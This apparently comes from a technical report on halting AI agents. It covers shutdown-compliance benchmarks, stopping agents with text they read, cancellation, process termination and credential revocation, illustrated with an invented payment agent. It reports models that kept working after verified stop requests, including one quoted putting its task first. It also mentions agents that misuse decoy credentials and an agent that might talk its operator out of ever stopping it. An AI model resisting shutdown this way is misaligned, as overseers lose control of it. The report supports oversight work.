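A much larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers models from 2026. It inserted a stop request into recordings of agents at work and recorded what a model did next. The tasks came from three collections, with 50 from each: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs on a command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, there were 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Asking for a delay counted as failing to stop.

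The researchers also ran a smaller version on two of the collections, with no way to verify the request. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model did not stop.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
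| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the signature check available, the average was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are far below those in the maths experiment, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison because Schlatter's models could interfere with the shutdown itself, while these models could only respond to a request.

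The jump in failures to stop in the columns without a check is at least partly reasonable. An agent that reads "terminate immediately" in the middle of a job cannot tell whether its operator wrote it, and models that ignore such messages may be guarding against impostors. The opposite mistake, stopping for anyone who asks, belongs with the measures against bypass. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain about 61% of the failures to stop on SWE-chat, which came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

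In about a quarter of the failures to stop on SWE-chat, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3, told that its budget was nearly gone and that it must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, although few of the models that gave this reason had used the signature check. On SWE-bench, more than half of the failures came with no explanation. A model's stated reason isn't necessarily the cause of its behaviour, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat it as one.

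In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without openly refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these failures.

### Stopping an agent with text it reads

Sometimes the person who needs to stop an agent doesn't control it. A website owner under attack from somebody else's agent can't revoke the agent's credentials or shut down its server, but can put text on the page for it to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether such text can stop an agent. It has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. In one setup, the agent's own instructions included an order to ignore any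 stop signal.

Lee and colleagues placed one of four kinds of text on the second page that each agent visited: a direct command, a legal warning citing real statutes, or one of two kinds produced by algorithms. A trial counted as a successful stop only if the agent halted when it first encountered the text, before doing any harm. The main measure excludes agents that refuse the harmful task before reaching that page. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the outset and 30 more halt at the text, the success rate is 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%.

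An agent's chance of halting depended strongly on the model. All four texts also halted harmless agents, which the researchers tested on 250 legitimate tasks. The halting rates are upper bounds because the experiment ensured that every agent still working would read the text. In practice, an agent might skip the page or remove the text. Site owners may still find this method worth trying as a last resort, but it uses the same channel as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Training models to ignore such instructions will probably make this kind of stop less effective too.

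### Objections to the experiments

Thorstad doubts that the maths experiment supports broad conclusions. It used one kind of task, continuing caused no harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. The models had also been told to finish the problems and given no reason to think shutdown mattered more.

Conflicting instructions are a fair explanation of why the models resisted, but a less reassuring one, because every stop order conflicts with an earlier order to do the task. A frightened manager may well type two words without giving a reason, and on SWE-chat models disobeyed plain requests to stop more often than any other kind, in 2.7% of cases. Clearer wording helps, and companies should write their stop messages in advance. ShutdownMod also partly answers the complaint about contrived tasks, since its recordings include real developers' work. However, all the recordings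 concern software, and the models could not actually carry out the commands they issued.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might behave well because it is being examined, or ignore a shutdown because nothing real depends on it, so the results could be biased either way. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were easy to recognise. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it, slightly below the 0.81 average that the same judges gave to transcripts of genuine use. Models still sometimes failed to stop on SWE-chat, so recognisable tests can't fully explain the failures. The judges' scores don't show whether the tested models recognised the tests.

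A harder gap to close is that ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it receives a request to stop, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write rules that require models to accept shutdown. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

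Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. *The Veto Variable* expects agents to treat human override as a cost, but it calls this kind of design the strongest available reply to its argument. It remains uncertain whether such training carries over to situations unlike those it covered.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar constructed a case in 2023 in which an AI system mostly would not obey an instruction to stop. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, including goals that differ wildly in new situations. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes. He is surely right that models generalise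 better than Krakovna and Kramar assumed, but the ShutdownMod results suggest that they do so unevenly. Qwen failed to stop 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, although both consist of programming tasks.

Training models to stop when told is still worthwhile. A model that complies can wind up its work in an orderly way, such as by recording a payment it has just made or telling a sub-agent to finish, which it can't do if its connection is cut. This approach also needs no special equipment. But a company that runs 100 agents with a failure rate of 3.6% should expect three or four to carry on after an order to stop. If all of them use the same model and receive the same message, they may fail together, so there could be no failures on most days and dozens on a bad one. Sending the message again may not help, since the same model will read it.

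Even a model that answers "terminate" has only produced output. In ShutdownMod, that answer counted as a stop, but it didn't end any process or cancel any queued work. For the supplier agent, the program still has to act on the answer, and it should be able to stop the payments even if the model answers differently.

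## How are an agent's output and its running tasks halted?

A company that doesn't want to rely on its model's cooperation can halt the software around the model. For the supplier agent, that takes both an output stop and an execution stop. If the company only emptied the queue of 40 payments, a program that still receives the model's output could add another.

### Where to cut the output

A model's reply can be cut off in three places. The provider can stop generation on the server that runs the model. The agent program can drop the stream, the connection that delivers the reply piece by piece. Or the software can receive the reply but not show it to the user.

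Only the cut at the server ends the computation, and even there the code doing the work has to check for the cancellation and stop. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, the front end detects that a customer has disconnected, marks the request as cancelled and passes the mark to the workers computing the reply, which must then check it and quit. According to NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture*, Dynamo's count of cancellations is the number of signals that workers received, not the number of computations that ended, and an operator could easily confuse the two. Some computations can't be interrupted at all. In a software kit from Tether, cancelling a translation or an image stops the results from coming back, but the work runs to completion in the background.

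Dropping the stream stops the work in some systems but not in others. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary OpenAI response. A response in background mode keeps running, and the program can reconnect later to collect the rest, so it must send a separate cancel command to end the response. Sending that command twice is harmless, which helps if someone isn't sure the first click worked. In a post on a Microsoft support forum, Jha (2025) described cancelling a background response within a second, seeing the status "cancelled", and finding the full text marked "completed" a few minutes later. One user's post about an older model is weak evidence, but checking the status a second time takes little effort.

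Hiding the reply from the user does the least to stop an agent. The supplier agent sends its payment requests straight to the program, so if the stop button only cleared the screen, payments would continue while the finance manager saw no activity.

### A request cut in half

Halting an agent's output can cut off an action request partway through. Anthropic's service sends each request as a series of text fragments, which the program joins and interprets once the last one has arrived. If the stream ends after the digits "12" in a request to pay 1,250 euros, the text lacks its closing bracket, so the program can't run it as it stands.

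Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* recommends reporting an unreadable request back to the model as an error. If the reply hit its length limit, the programmer can either ask again or repair the partial text. Repair would be a bad choice for payments, because simply adding the missing bracket would turn the fragment into a valid order to pay 12 euros. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent programs, lists running a half-written request as one way they go wrong. Joshi's own program had a related fault, in that it stored a partial reply as complete when a stream closed without a stated reason.

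Discarding the fragment is safe, but the program may then try again. Programmers usually treat truncated output as a fault, since the cause is normally a length limit or a bad connection. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises them to raise the limit and retry when a reply ends inside a tool request, and to try another Claude model when one refuses. Both are sensible in ordinary operation, but none of the seven reasons Anthropic lists for the end of a reply is an operator's order to stop, so the order has to reach the program some other way. Otherwise the program may simply retry after an output stop, possibly with a different model.

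The usual remedy is a stop flag, a stored value that the program checks before every request to the model and every tool call. If the operator sets the flag before cutting the output, the program won't retry the request. The check before each tool call also stops the program from running calls that the model requested before the cut.

To save time, many programs start harmless operations, such as reading a file, before the model has finished its reply. Joshi warns that if the reply is then lost, a command can keep running under an identifier that the model never received. Joshi's checklist includes a rule that no new tool call or model request may follow a stop, but Joshi's program failed at least part of the test for that rule.

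### Asking a task to end

In cooperative cancellation, the runtime (the software that launches and tracks an agent's tasks) sends a task a request to end, and the task shuts itself down. When the task reaches a point in its code that checks for such requests, it stops taking on new work, closes its files, records its progress and exits.

How an agent should respond to a stop request depends on when the request arrives. *Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for coding agents that responds differently at four points. If the model has issued several operations and none has begun, the engine records a "cancelled" result for each. If an operation is about to begin, the engine skips it. During an operation, the engine distinguishes a person's refusal, which stays in the conversation history, from an ordinary abort. After the operations end, it discards unfinished results and does not call the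 model for another step.

The "cancelled" entries are needed because model interfaces commonly reject a conversation in which a tool request has no result. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, likewise marks each pending call as interrupted by the user. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) adds an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. These entries keep the conversation consistent, but they record only what the program did, so a payment marked "interrupted" may still have gone through at the bank.

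Whether and how soon a cancelled task stops depends on how its programmer wrote it. Zhan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's kit for building agents, an asynchronous tool stops at its next waiting point, for example when it pauses for an answer from the network. A synchronous tool doesn't stop. CrewAI, another framework, has no cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

In Khan's tests, tools running on separate threads carried out their actions after the calling program had been notified that the run was cancelled. Time limits failed in a similar way. Some frameworks reported a timeout but the action still happened, and one kept the caller waiting past the deadline before the action happened anyway. Another did not allow a time limit on any tool that it couldn't cancel. This is the better design because the programmer finds out before an emergency that the tool can't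 be cancelled.

An acknowledged cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped, so the operator has to wait for the task's final status and, where money is involved, check with the bank. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension for long-running work, a task's final status can still be "completed" after its cancellation is acknowledged.

### Forcing a task to end

If a task doesn't end when asked, the operating system can forcibly end its process. This doesn't require the process to cooperate, but it gives the process no chance to clean up.

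Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, combines the two methods. When an operator deletes a pod (one or more programs that run together), Kubernetes sends each program a TERM signal, which asks it to finish. By default the programs have 30 seconds before Kubernetes sends KILL, which ends any process still running. A programmer can supply a clean-up script to run before TERM, and if that script is still running when the time is up, it gets 2 more seconds.

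A longer grace period means fewer half-finished tasks but more time for harm. If the supplier agent sent a payment every 2 seconds and ignored TERM, it would send 15 more payments in 30 seconds. Its program should therefore refuse new payments as soon as the signal arrives and spend the remaining time on records. The company can also shorten the period. But if it forces an immediate deletion, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the system removes the pod from its list without waiting for confirmation that the programs have ended, so an empty list proves nothing. (Kubernetes also restarts ended programs by default, which is a matter for restart control.)

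Forced termination misses any process that nobody remembered. To address this, Khan proposes SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that every action with an outside effect must pass through. Once the operator cancels a run, the gate blocks all further actions from it, including those by leftover threads. It blocked every violation Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. Full protection requires every route to the outside world to go through the gate, so a company isn't fully protected if an old script can reach the bank directly.

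### Keeping track of the tree

An agent's tasks form a tree. The supplier agent's main program is the root, its two sub-agents are branches, and each tool call is a child of the task that made it. The runtime has to record this tree because a sub-agent running as a separate process or on another company's server can outlive its parent. In Dynamo, programmers can link each new request to the one that caused it, and cancelling the parent then sends the same signal to every linked child but not to unlinked ones.

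The guarantees are weaker between organisations. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a program that receives a cancellation "may" cancel the nested activities too, but doesn't have to. A2A, a protocol through which agents give one another tasks, has a command to cancel a single task but none to cancel them all, as Zhan and colleagues note, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one. The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 dropped even the command for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A runtime that loses a task's identifier can no longer recover it from a list, and can't cancel the task without it. The runtime should therefore save each identifier to permanent storage as soon as it receives it.

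The order of cancellation matters too. If the runtime ends the two sub-agents while the main program is still working, the program may treat them as crashed and launch replacements. It is safer to block the whole tree from starting new tasks, then send the cancellations, and then wait for each branch to report that it has stopped.

Tasks also depend on one another in ways the tree doesn't record. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager divides a job among agents that operate computers. Cancelling one part kills its process, but the parts waiting for it then go ahead as if it had finished. That rule is reasonable for gathering information, where a partial answer is better than none. It would be dangerous for the supplier agent, because cancelling the sub-agent that compares invoices with purchase orders would release the payments waiting for its check.

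### Queues and schedules

The 40 payments are in a queue, outside the tree. A queue is a stored list, and engineers use one because it remains after the program that filled it stops. The nightly job is only an entry in the server's scheduler, so it has no process to cancel in the afternoon. If the company cancels every running task and does nothing else, the payments will still be in the queue tonight when the job starts a program to process them.

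Clearing the queue and disabling the schedule each need their own command. The operator should pause the workers, the programs that take items off the queue, before counting what is left, because a worker may have taken a payment but not yet sent it. Holding the queue is usually better than deleting it, since most of the 40 payments are probably correct and the suppliers will expect them.

Anduril's *CancelTask*, a command in the defence company's software for assigning tasks to agents, also treats sent and unsent tasks differently. If the system hasn't yet sent a task to an agent, the command cancels it immediately. Otherwise, the request goes to that agent, which decides whether cancelling is still possible and reports back. Similarly, the 40 queued payments can be cancelled immediately, but the bank decides whether the 3 sent ones still can be.

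*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, has a separate category for failures to halt. An agent fails if, after a stop signal, it runs a queued operation, publishes results, or says that it has paused while still calling tools. It passes if it holds or cancels the queue, records where it stopped, and asks for clearance before resuming.

### Three ways to stop a machine

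IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's robot arms. These categories were written for motors, but they fit agents fairly well.

| Category | On a machine | On an agent | Main risk for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | The operating system kills every process | Nobody knows which actions finished |
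| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program refuses new work and settles what it has begun, then the operating system ends it | The program does more harm while it winds down |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The program pauses, with its processes and credentials intact | It resumes by mistake, or part of it never paused |

A category 0 stop is the fastest, but not necessarily the safest. A robot arm that loses power can swing off its programmed path because each joint brakes as hard as it can, while an arm in a category 1 stop stays on the path until it stands still. Similarly, killing an agent after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment leaves the payment unrecorded.

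*Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor, says that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in case of danger, only for a change of operating mode. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has everything it needs to act. A pause may also miss actions running in parallel, as Khan found, although Strands Agents, another framework, lets a programmer pause a whole batch of tool calls at once.

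The practical choice is between category 0 and category 1, and it depends on whether the program can be trusted to shut itself down properly. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, its robots use category 0 when a safety limit is exceeded or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A wrong account number in otherwise healthy software calls for category 1. If an attacker has taken over the program, a 30-second orderly shutdown gives the attacker another 30 seconds to act, so the company should kill the program immediately and repair any damage afterward. Kubernetes' sequence starts as a category 1 stop and becomes category 0 when the time runs out.

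The comparison is imperfect because cutting a robot's power stops all its motors, while killing the supplier agent's program is a category 0 stop only on the rented server and stops nothing at the bank.

### Half-finished work

If the program stops before receiving the bank's response to a payment, staff could pay the supplier twice by resending the payment or leave the supplier unpaid by not resending it.

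If the bank supports it, engineers can avoid this dilemma by attaching a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key, to each request. The bank stores the identifier with the outcome of the payment. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the bank returns the stored outcome instead of making a new payment, so the program can safely repeat a request whose answer it never received.

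The identifier should come from the invoice, not from the attempt. If the agent program made up a new one each time, the bank would take a retry for a new payment. Agent software can repeat actions when it resumes or replays work. In one framework design that Khan tested, resuming after a pause ran the earlier steps again, so an action before the pause happened twice. Zhan and colleagues report that replaying from a saved point in CrewAI runs every later task again. But a corrected payment needs a new identifier. If the staff fix the account number and reuse the old identifier, a bank that checks only the identifier will return the old result, and the supplier will stay unpaid.

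A log can show which payments are in doubt. Joshi's rule is to record each action with an outside effect before running it. The program writes "about to pay invoice 118", sends the request and then writes the bank's answer. If invoice 118 has no entry, the program never sent the payment. If it has both entries, the outcome is known. If it has only the first, somebody has to ask the bank. A program that logged only after acting would have no record of the payments in doubt.

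Once the staff know what happened, they can undo some of it with compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones, such as refunding a payment or cancelling an order. A compensating action can fail like any other, so it needs its own identifier and log entry. It also rarely restores the original position exactly, since a refunded payment may still have incurred a bank fee or left a supplier's account confused for a week. Other actions cannot be offset. A correction can follow an e-mail that someone has read, but it cannot make them forget the original, and people who have seen a leaked password or customer list cannot be made to forget it either.

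Letting an agent clean up after itself calls for caution. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and compared the results with uninterrupted runs. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or failed to bring the site into line with the new request. These were changes of mind, not emergency stops, but cleaning up after a stop takes much the same skill. An agent with a wrong account number in its memory is an especially poor choice for cleanup.

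### Reaching a safe state

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems so that they halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it doesn't specify what counts as one, so each system needs its own definition. For the supplier agent, a safe state would mean that no process, queue or schedule can start another payment, that someone has established or is establishing the outcome of every payment already sent, and that suppliers have not been left with false information. Staff would also need to be able to see which invoices are still due, because stopping supplier payments altogether would cause harm too.

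The staff need records for this, and a careless stop can destroy them. Kubernetes deletes a pod's temporary storage along with the pod, so stopping the program by deleting its pod also destroys any log kept there. The company should store the log elsewhere, where the agent can add entries but not edit them. It should also keep a copy of the queue, the tree of tasks with their identifiers, and the agent's conversation and memory, and record the time of each stop command and each response to it.

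Ordinary software conventions can lose the record of what a cancelled task did. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a program ignore any response that arrives after it cancels a request, and its extension for long-running tasks allows the program to delete all its data about a task as soon as it has requested cancellation. This saves memory after a web search, but after a payment the late response may be the only message confirming that the money went out, so the program should log it even though it takes no further action. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specified what a stop must preserve.

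### The supplier agent's afternoon

The following timeline assumes that the company has built these controls and that the agent program works properly apart from the wrong account number. The times and outcomes are invented.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The finance manager orders a stop, which sets the stop flag and holds the queue | 40 payments stay where they are |
| 14:00:01 | The program cancels the model's response and discards a half-written request | The flag prevents a retry |
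| 14:00:02 | The runtime sends a cancellation to both sub-agents and the main program | The 30-second grace period begins |
| 14:00:05 | The main program and the invoice sub-agent save their records and exit | The sub-agent that writes to suppliers is stuck in a slow search |
| 14:00:32 | The operating system kills the remaining sub-agent | No agent process is running |
| 14:01 | An administrator disables the nightly job | Nothing will start tonight |
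| 14:05 | The staff look up the 3 sent payments through their own bank login | One has settled, one is pending, and the bank has no record of the third |
| 14:10 | The bank cancels the pending payment at the staff's request | The e-mail to that supplier is now wrong |
| 14:20 | The staff write to the supplier | The supplier knows that the payment will be late |

The 40 queued payments are easy to resolve. The staff compare each account number with the supplier's paperwork, manually release the payments that match and cancel the rest. Killing the second sub-agent left nothing to clean up, because it was only searching old correspondence. If it had been sending an email, someone would have had to check the outbox.

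The 3 sent payments need more care. If the settled one went to the wrong account, the company has to ask for the money back. The third is the hardest to handle, because the log shows an intention to pay but the bank has no record of the request. The request may have been lost or may still be waiting in an intermediate system. The staff should check again before paying that invoice by hand. If the account number was right, they should reuse the original identifier so that the invoice isn't paid twice if the first request arrives late.

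If the manager had simply ordered the server switched off at 14:00:00, the 3 payments would have had the same status at the bank, but the staff might have had no log showing it. The queue and the nightly job would have stayed on the server's disk, ready to run once somebody switched it back on.

Neither approach revokes the agent's bank token, which still works at 14:20.

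## How is an agent's authority to act taken away?

In the supplier agent case, no agent process is running at 14:20, but the bank token still works, as does any copy of it in a backup, a log file or a forgotten process. The company could search for these copies one at a time, or it could have the bank refuse the token. Because the bank checks the token, refusing it there blocks every copy. This works even if nobody can find or end the process that sends the requests.

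In a small test, *Optional Traps* (2026) gave a group of AI agents hostile roles and had them interact with a server that offered decoy credentials. Three agents used the decoys, and the server revoked each one's access the first time it did so. The three kept running and sent 58 more requests, all of which the server refused, while other agents kept their access. The server could revoke access individually because each agent had its own signed identity. If they had shared one key, it could only have cut off all of them or none. However, the agents were not formidable opponents, since all 90 of their attempts to export data went to an address that didn't exist.

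### Keys and tokens

Agents use several kinds of credentials, and some are much easier to revoke than others. A long-lived key is a string that a service issues once and accepts until somebody replaces it. Programmers find it convenient because it doesn't expire and interrupt their software, but someone who finds a forgotten copy can still use it to get into the account years later.

An access token usually lasts for minutes or hours. OAuth is the standard many services use to give software limited access to an account. Under OAuth, a program may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A delegated token gives a sub-agent authority that another agent already has, ideally only part of it.

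Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) argues that agents now get the worst kind of credential: secrets that are easy to copy and give too much access, protected by controls that the agent "can be talked out of". It proposes keeping the keys in hardware, so that software can use a key but not copy it. A service can also tie a token to a private key that the sender must prove it holds. A token stolen without its key is then useless, as *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) notes, but the original agent can still use its own token.

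The effect of revoking a credential also depends on whose it is. Agents often act under a person's login, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. If the supplier agent used the finance manager's login, cutting it off would also lock her out of the bank when she needed to look up the 3 sent payments. The bank's records also wouldn't show which payments she had made and which the agent had.

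### Why a revoked token can still work

An authorization server, the system that issues tokens, can write the permissions and expiry time into a token and sign it digitally. The bank's payment interface then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server, which is fast and works even when the server is down. But revoking the token changes only a record on the server, which the payment interface never reads. The signature is still valid, so the token works until it expires.

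The alternative is a token that only points to a record on the authorization server. The payment interface has to look up that record for each request, so a revocation takes effect at the next one.

The standard way to revoke a token is to send it to a special address on the authorization server, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies. Several details of this standard could catch out an operator in a hurry:

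- The server must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that it can revoke access tokens too. On a server that can't, an access token outlives the refresh token it came from.
- Revoking an access token doesn't necessarily revoke the refresh token, which the program could then exchange for a new access token. The operator should therefore revoke the refresh token first.
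- The server reports success even if the token it received was invalid. An operator who pastes the wrong string gets the same answer as one who pastes the right one.
- The request has to come from the program to which the server issued the token. If only the agent program has the login details for that, the company needs another route, such as withdrawing its permission as the account holder.

When an issuer revokes an agent's authority, the system that receives the agent's actions must also enforce the revocation. Zhu and Wang simulated shutdowns in which an action was already scheduled. The action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only revoked the authority at the issuer. It failed once they added a barrier at the receiving system that rejected anything relying on the old authority.

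### Making the refusal come sooner

The most direct remedy is to check the token at every use. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a method in which the receiving service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether it is active. If the authorization server can't determine a token's state, it should reply that the token is inactive, which is a fail-closed design. Each check adds a network request, so services may cache the reply for a while, during which they can accept a revoked token. Richer therefore allows highly sensitive services to turn off caching completely, which increases traffic and load.

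The issuer can send the service a message instead of waiting for it to check whether a token is still valid. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard format for such messages, which can report, for example, that a session has ended or an account may be compromised. This doesn't slow ordinary calls, but the service has to subscribe to the messages and act on them, and if a message is lost, the token keeps working.

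With a short lease, the issuer can cut off an agent without sending a message. The agent's token expires after a few minutes, and the issuer refuses to renew it. This method also fails closed, so an outage at the issuer stops healthy agents when their leases run out. The clocks have to agree, because a service whose clock runs ten minutes slow will accept a five-minute token for fifteen minutes. Short leases are far from universal. In the A2A protocol, tokens have no enforced expiry, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that some remain valid for hours.

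With a broker, the agent never holds the real key. It sends its request to a gateway, which checks the agent's own token and adds the key the bank requires. South describes this arrangement mainly as a bridge to older services that weren't designed for agents, but the gateway is also a good place for a cutoff. The company can block the agent's requests there without help from the bank, even if the bank offers only long-lived keys. The drawbacks are that every call has to pass through the gateway, a gateway failure stops every agent behind it, and an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all the keys.

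| Method | How long a revoked credential can still work | Cost in speed | If the issuer or gateway is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation alone, with a signed token | Until it expires | None | Current tokens keep working, and nobody can revoke them |
| Check at each use | Until any stored answer runs out | One extra request per check | The service has to refuse everyone or take a risk |
| Security-event signal | Until the message arrives and the service acts on it | None on ordinary calls | No warning goes out |
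| Short lease | Until the lease ends | A renewal every few minutes | Agents lose access as their leases end |
| Broker | Until the gateway applies the order | A detour on every call | Every agent behind it stops |

Revocation messages and expiry times work better together. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal and technical scheme in which the issuer sends out each revocation immediately and every credential also has an expiry time. An organisation that misses the message still stops accepting the credential when it expires.

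### How much can an agent do before the refusal?

An agent whose authority has been revoked can still act until the receiving system refuses it, so the remaining exposure is the agent's rate of action multiplied by that delay. For an agent that makes 2 calls a second, the upper limits are as follows.

| Time until refusal | Calculation | Calls that can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes left on a signed token | 2 × 3,600 | 7,200 |
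| 5 minutes left | 2 × 300 | 600 |
| 10 seconds left on a stored check | 2 × 10 | 20 |

The time runs from the revocation, so any delay between noticing a problem and revoking authority allows more calls. Three minutes spent looking for an administrator would add 360. If each of the two sub-agents has its own token and works at the same speed as the main program, the totals triple.

For the supplier agent, cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes might not stop any payments. At 2 payments a second, the program would get through its queue of 40 in 20 seconds, and a token with at least that long left would let them all through. A permission check whose result is stored for only 10 seconds would block at least half of them. With the five-minute token, the company would also have to hold the queue or find a faster way to refuse payments.

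A credential can also expire after a set number of uses instead of a set time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated a sales agent that made 100 calls per time step and lost its permission at the start. With a token that lasted 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls. Checking the token every 23 steps cut this to 2,400, and sending a revocation that took 5 steps to arrive cut it to 500. A credential limited to 50 uses allowed only 50 unauthorised calls. The agent worked at a constant speed, so these results are little more than multiplication, but they illustrate the advantage of a use limit, which a faster agent reaches sooner but can't exceed.

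A use limit requires more frequent renewal. With 50 uses per credential, 2% of calls need a renewal, and with 10 uses, 10% do. In a second simulation, of slower agents at a bank, the limit gave no such advantage. All four methods let through about 15 to 35 calls on average, and sending out the revocation let through the fewest. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, also points out that a use limit doesn't account for how harmful each use is, so a hijacked agent with five payments left could choose the five largest.

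### Revoking a chain of credentials

If the supplier agent's main program gave each sub-agent a token derived from its own, revoking the main program's token should also revoke the sub-agents' tokens. Under OAuth, a server that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant of permission, if it can revoke access tokens. That rule doesn't cover a token that a sub-agent obtained from a different service.

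Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that OAuth tokens are a poor way to trace such chains because each token belongs to one service. It can't link an agent's activity across services or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. They propose an agent ID, a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent, which could carry certificates about its properties and connect it to its sub-agents. An investigator who found one misbehaving sub-agent could then look for the agent's other sub-agents. IDs help only if other parties recognise them, and Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of ID use could show attackers which agents are worth targeting.

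*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme in which revoking a credential also revokes every credential derived from it, and each derived credential must stay within the limits of the one above it. If an agent launches a copy outside the rules, the copy has no derived credential to revoke, but it also has none to show to organisations that deal only with registered agents. It could still deal with everyone else, so the benefit depends on how many organisations join. The paper lists testing the scheme in practice among its open questions.

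Some token formats let an agent create a token with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. This is quick and works offline, but the issuer then has no list of the tokens it would need to revoke. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation calls revocation along such chains of tokens "largely unsolved". A service can check every link in the chain when it receives a token, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that the check takes longer as the chain grows.

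Revoking everything below a certain point can also go too far. Suppose the sub-agent that checks invoices works for the audit department as well, under a separate permission. Cutting off the whole branch would stop the audit work too. *VERA* (2026) instead defines exactly which agents should lose their authority when one link disappears. If *G* is the network of permissions and *e* is the link to remove, the agents to cut off are

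reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning all those with a valid path of permission before the removal, minus those that still have one afterwards. If the finance department withdraws its permission from the main program, the main program and the sub-agent that writes to suppliers lose their only path. The invoice checker keeps its path through the audit department. This assumes that either department's permission is enough by itself. If the checker needed both, it would have to stop.

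Zhu and Wang add a safeguard for agents that survive in this way. The checker must switch explicitly to the audit department's authority, and the new authority must not depend on the old. Otherwise the checker could keep making finance's payments while appearing to do only audit work.

### Taking away only part of the authority

Limiting an agent's access is sometimes better than cutting it off completely. If the company has doubts about one account number, it could make the agent's bank access read-only, so that staff could still ask it which invoices were due. A full cutoff can also affect a legitimate agent. *Optional Traps* describes a run in which such an agent had the correct key in its instructions but tried a "leaked" one it found, and the server revoked its access.

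*Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. A company can shrink the usable part as soon as a warning arrives and restore it later without issuing a new grant. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise suggests narrowing an agent's permissions when ending them would cause a significant loss.

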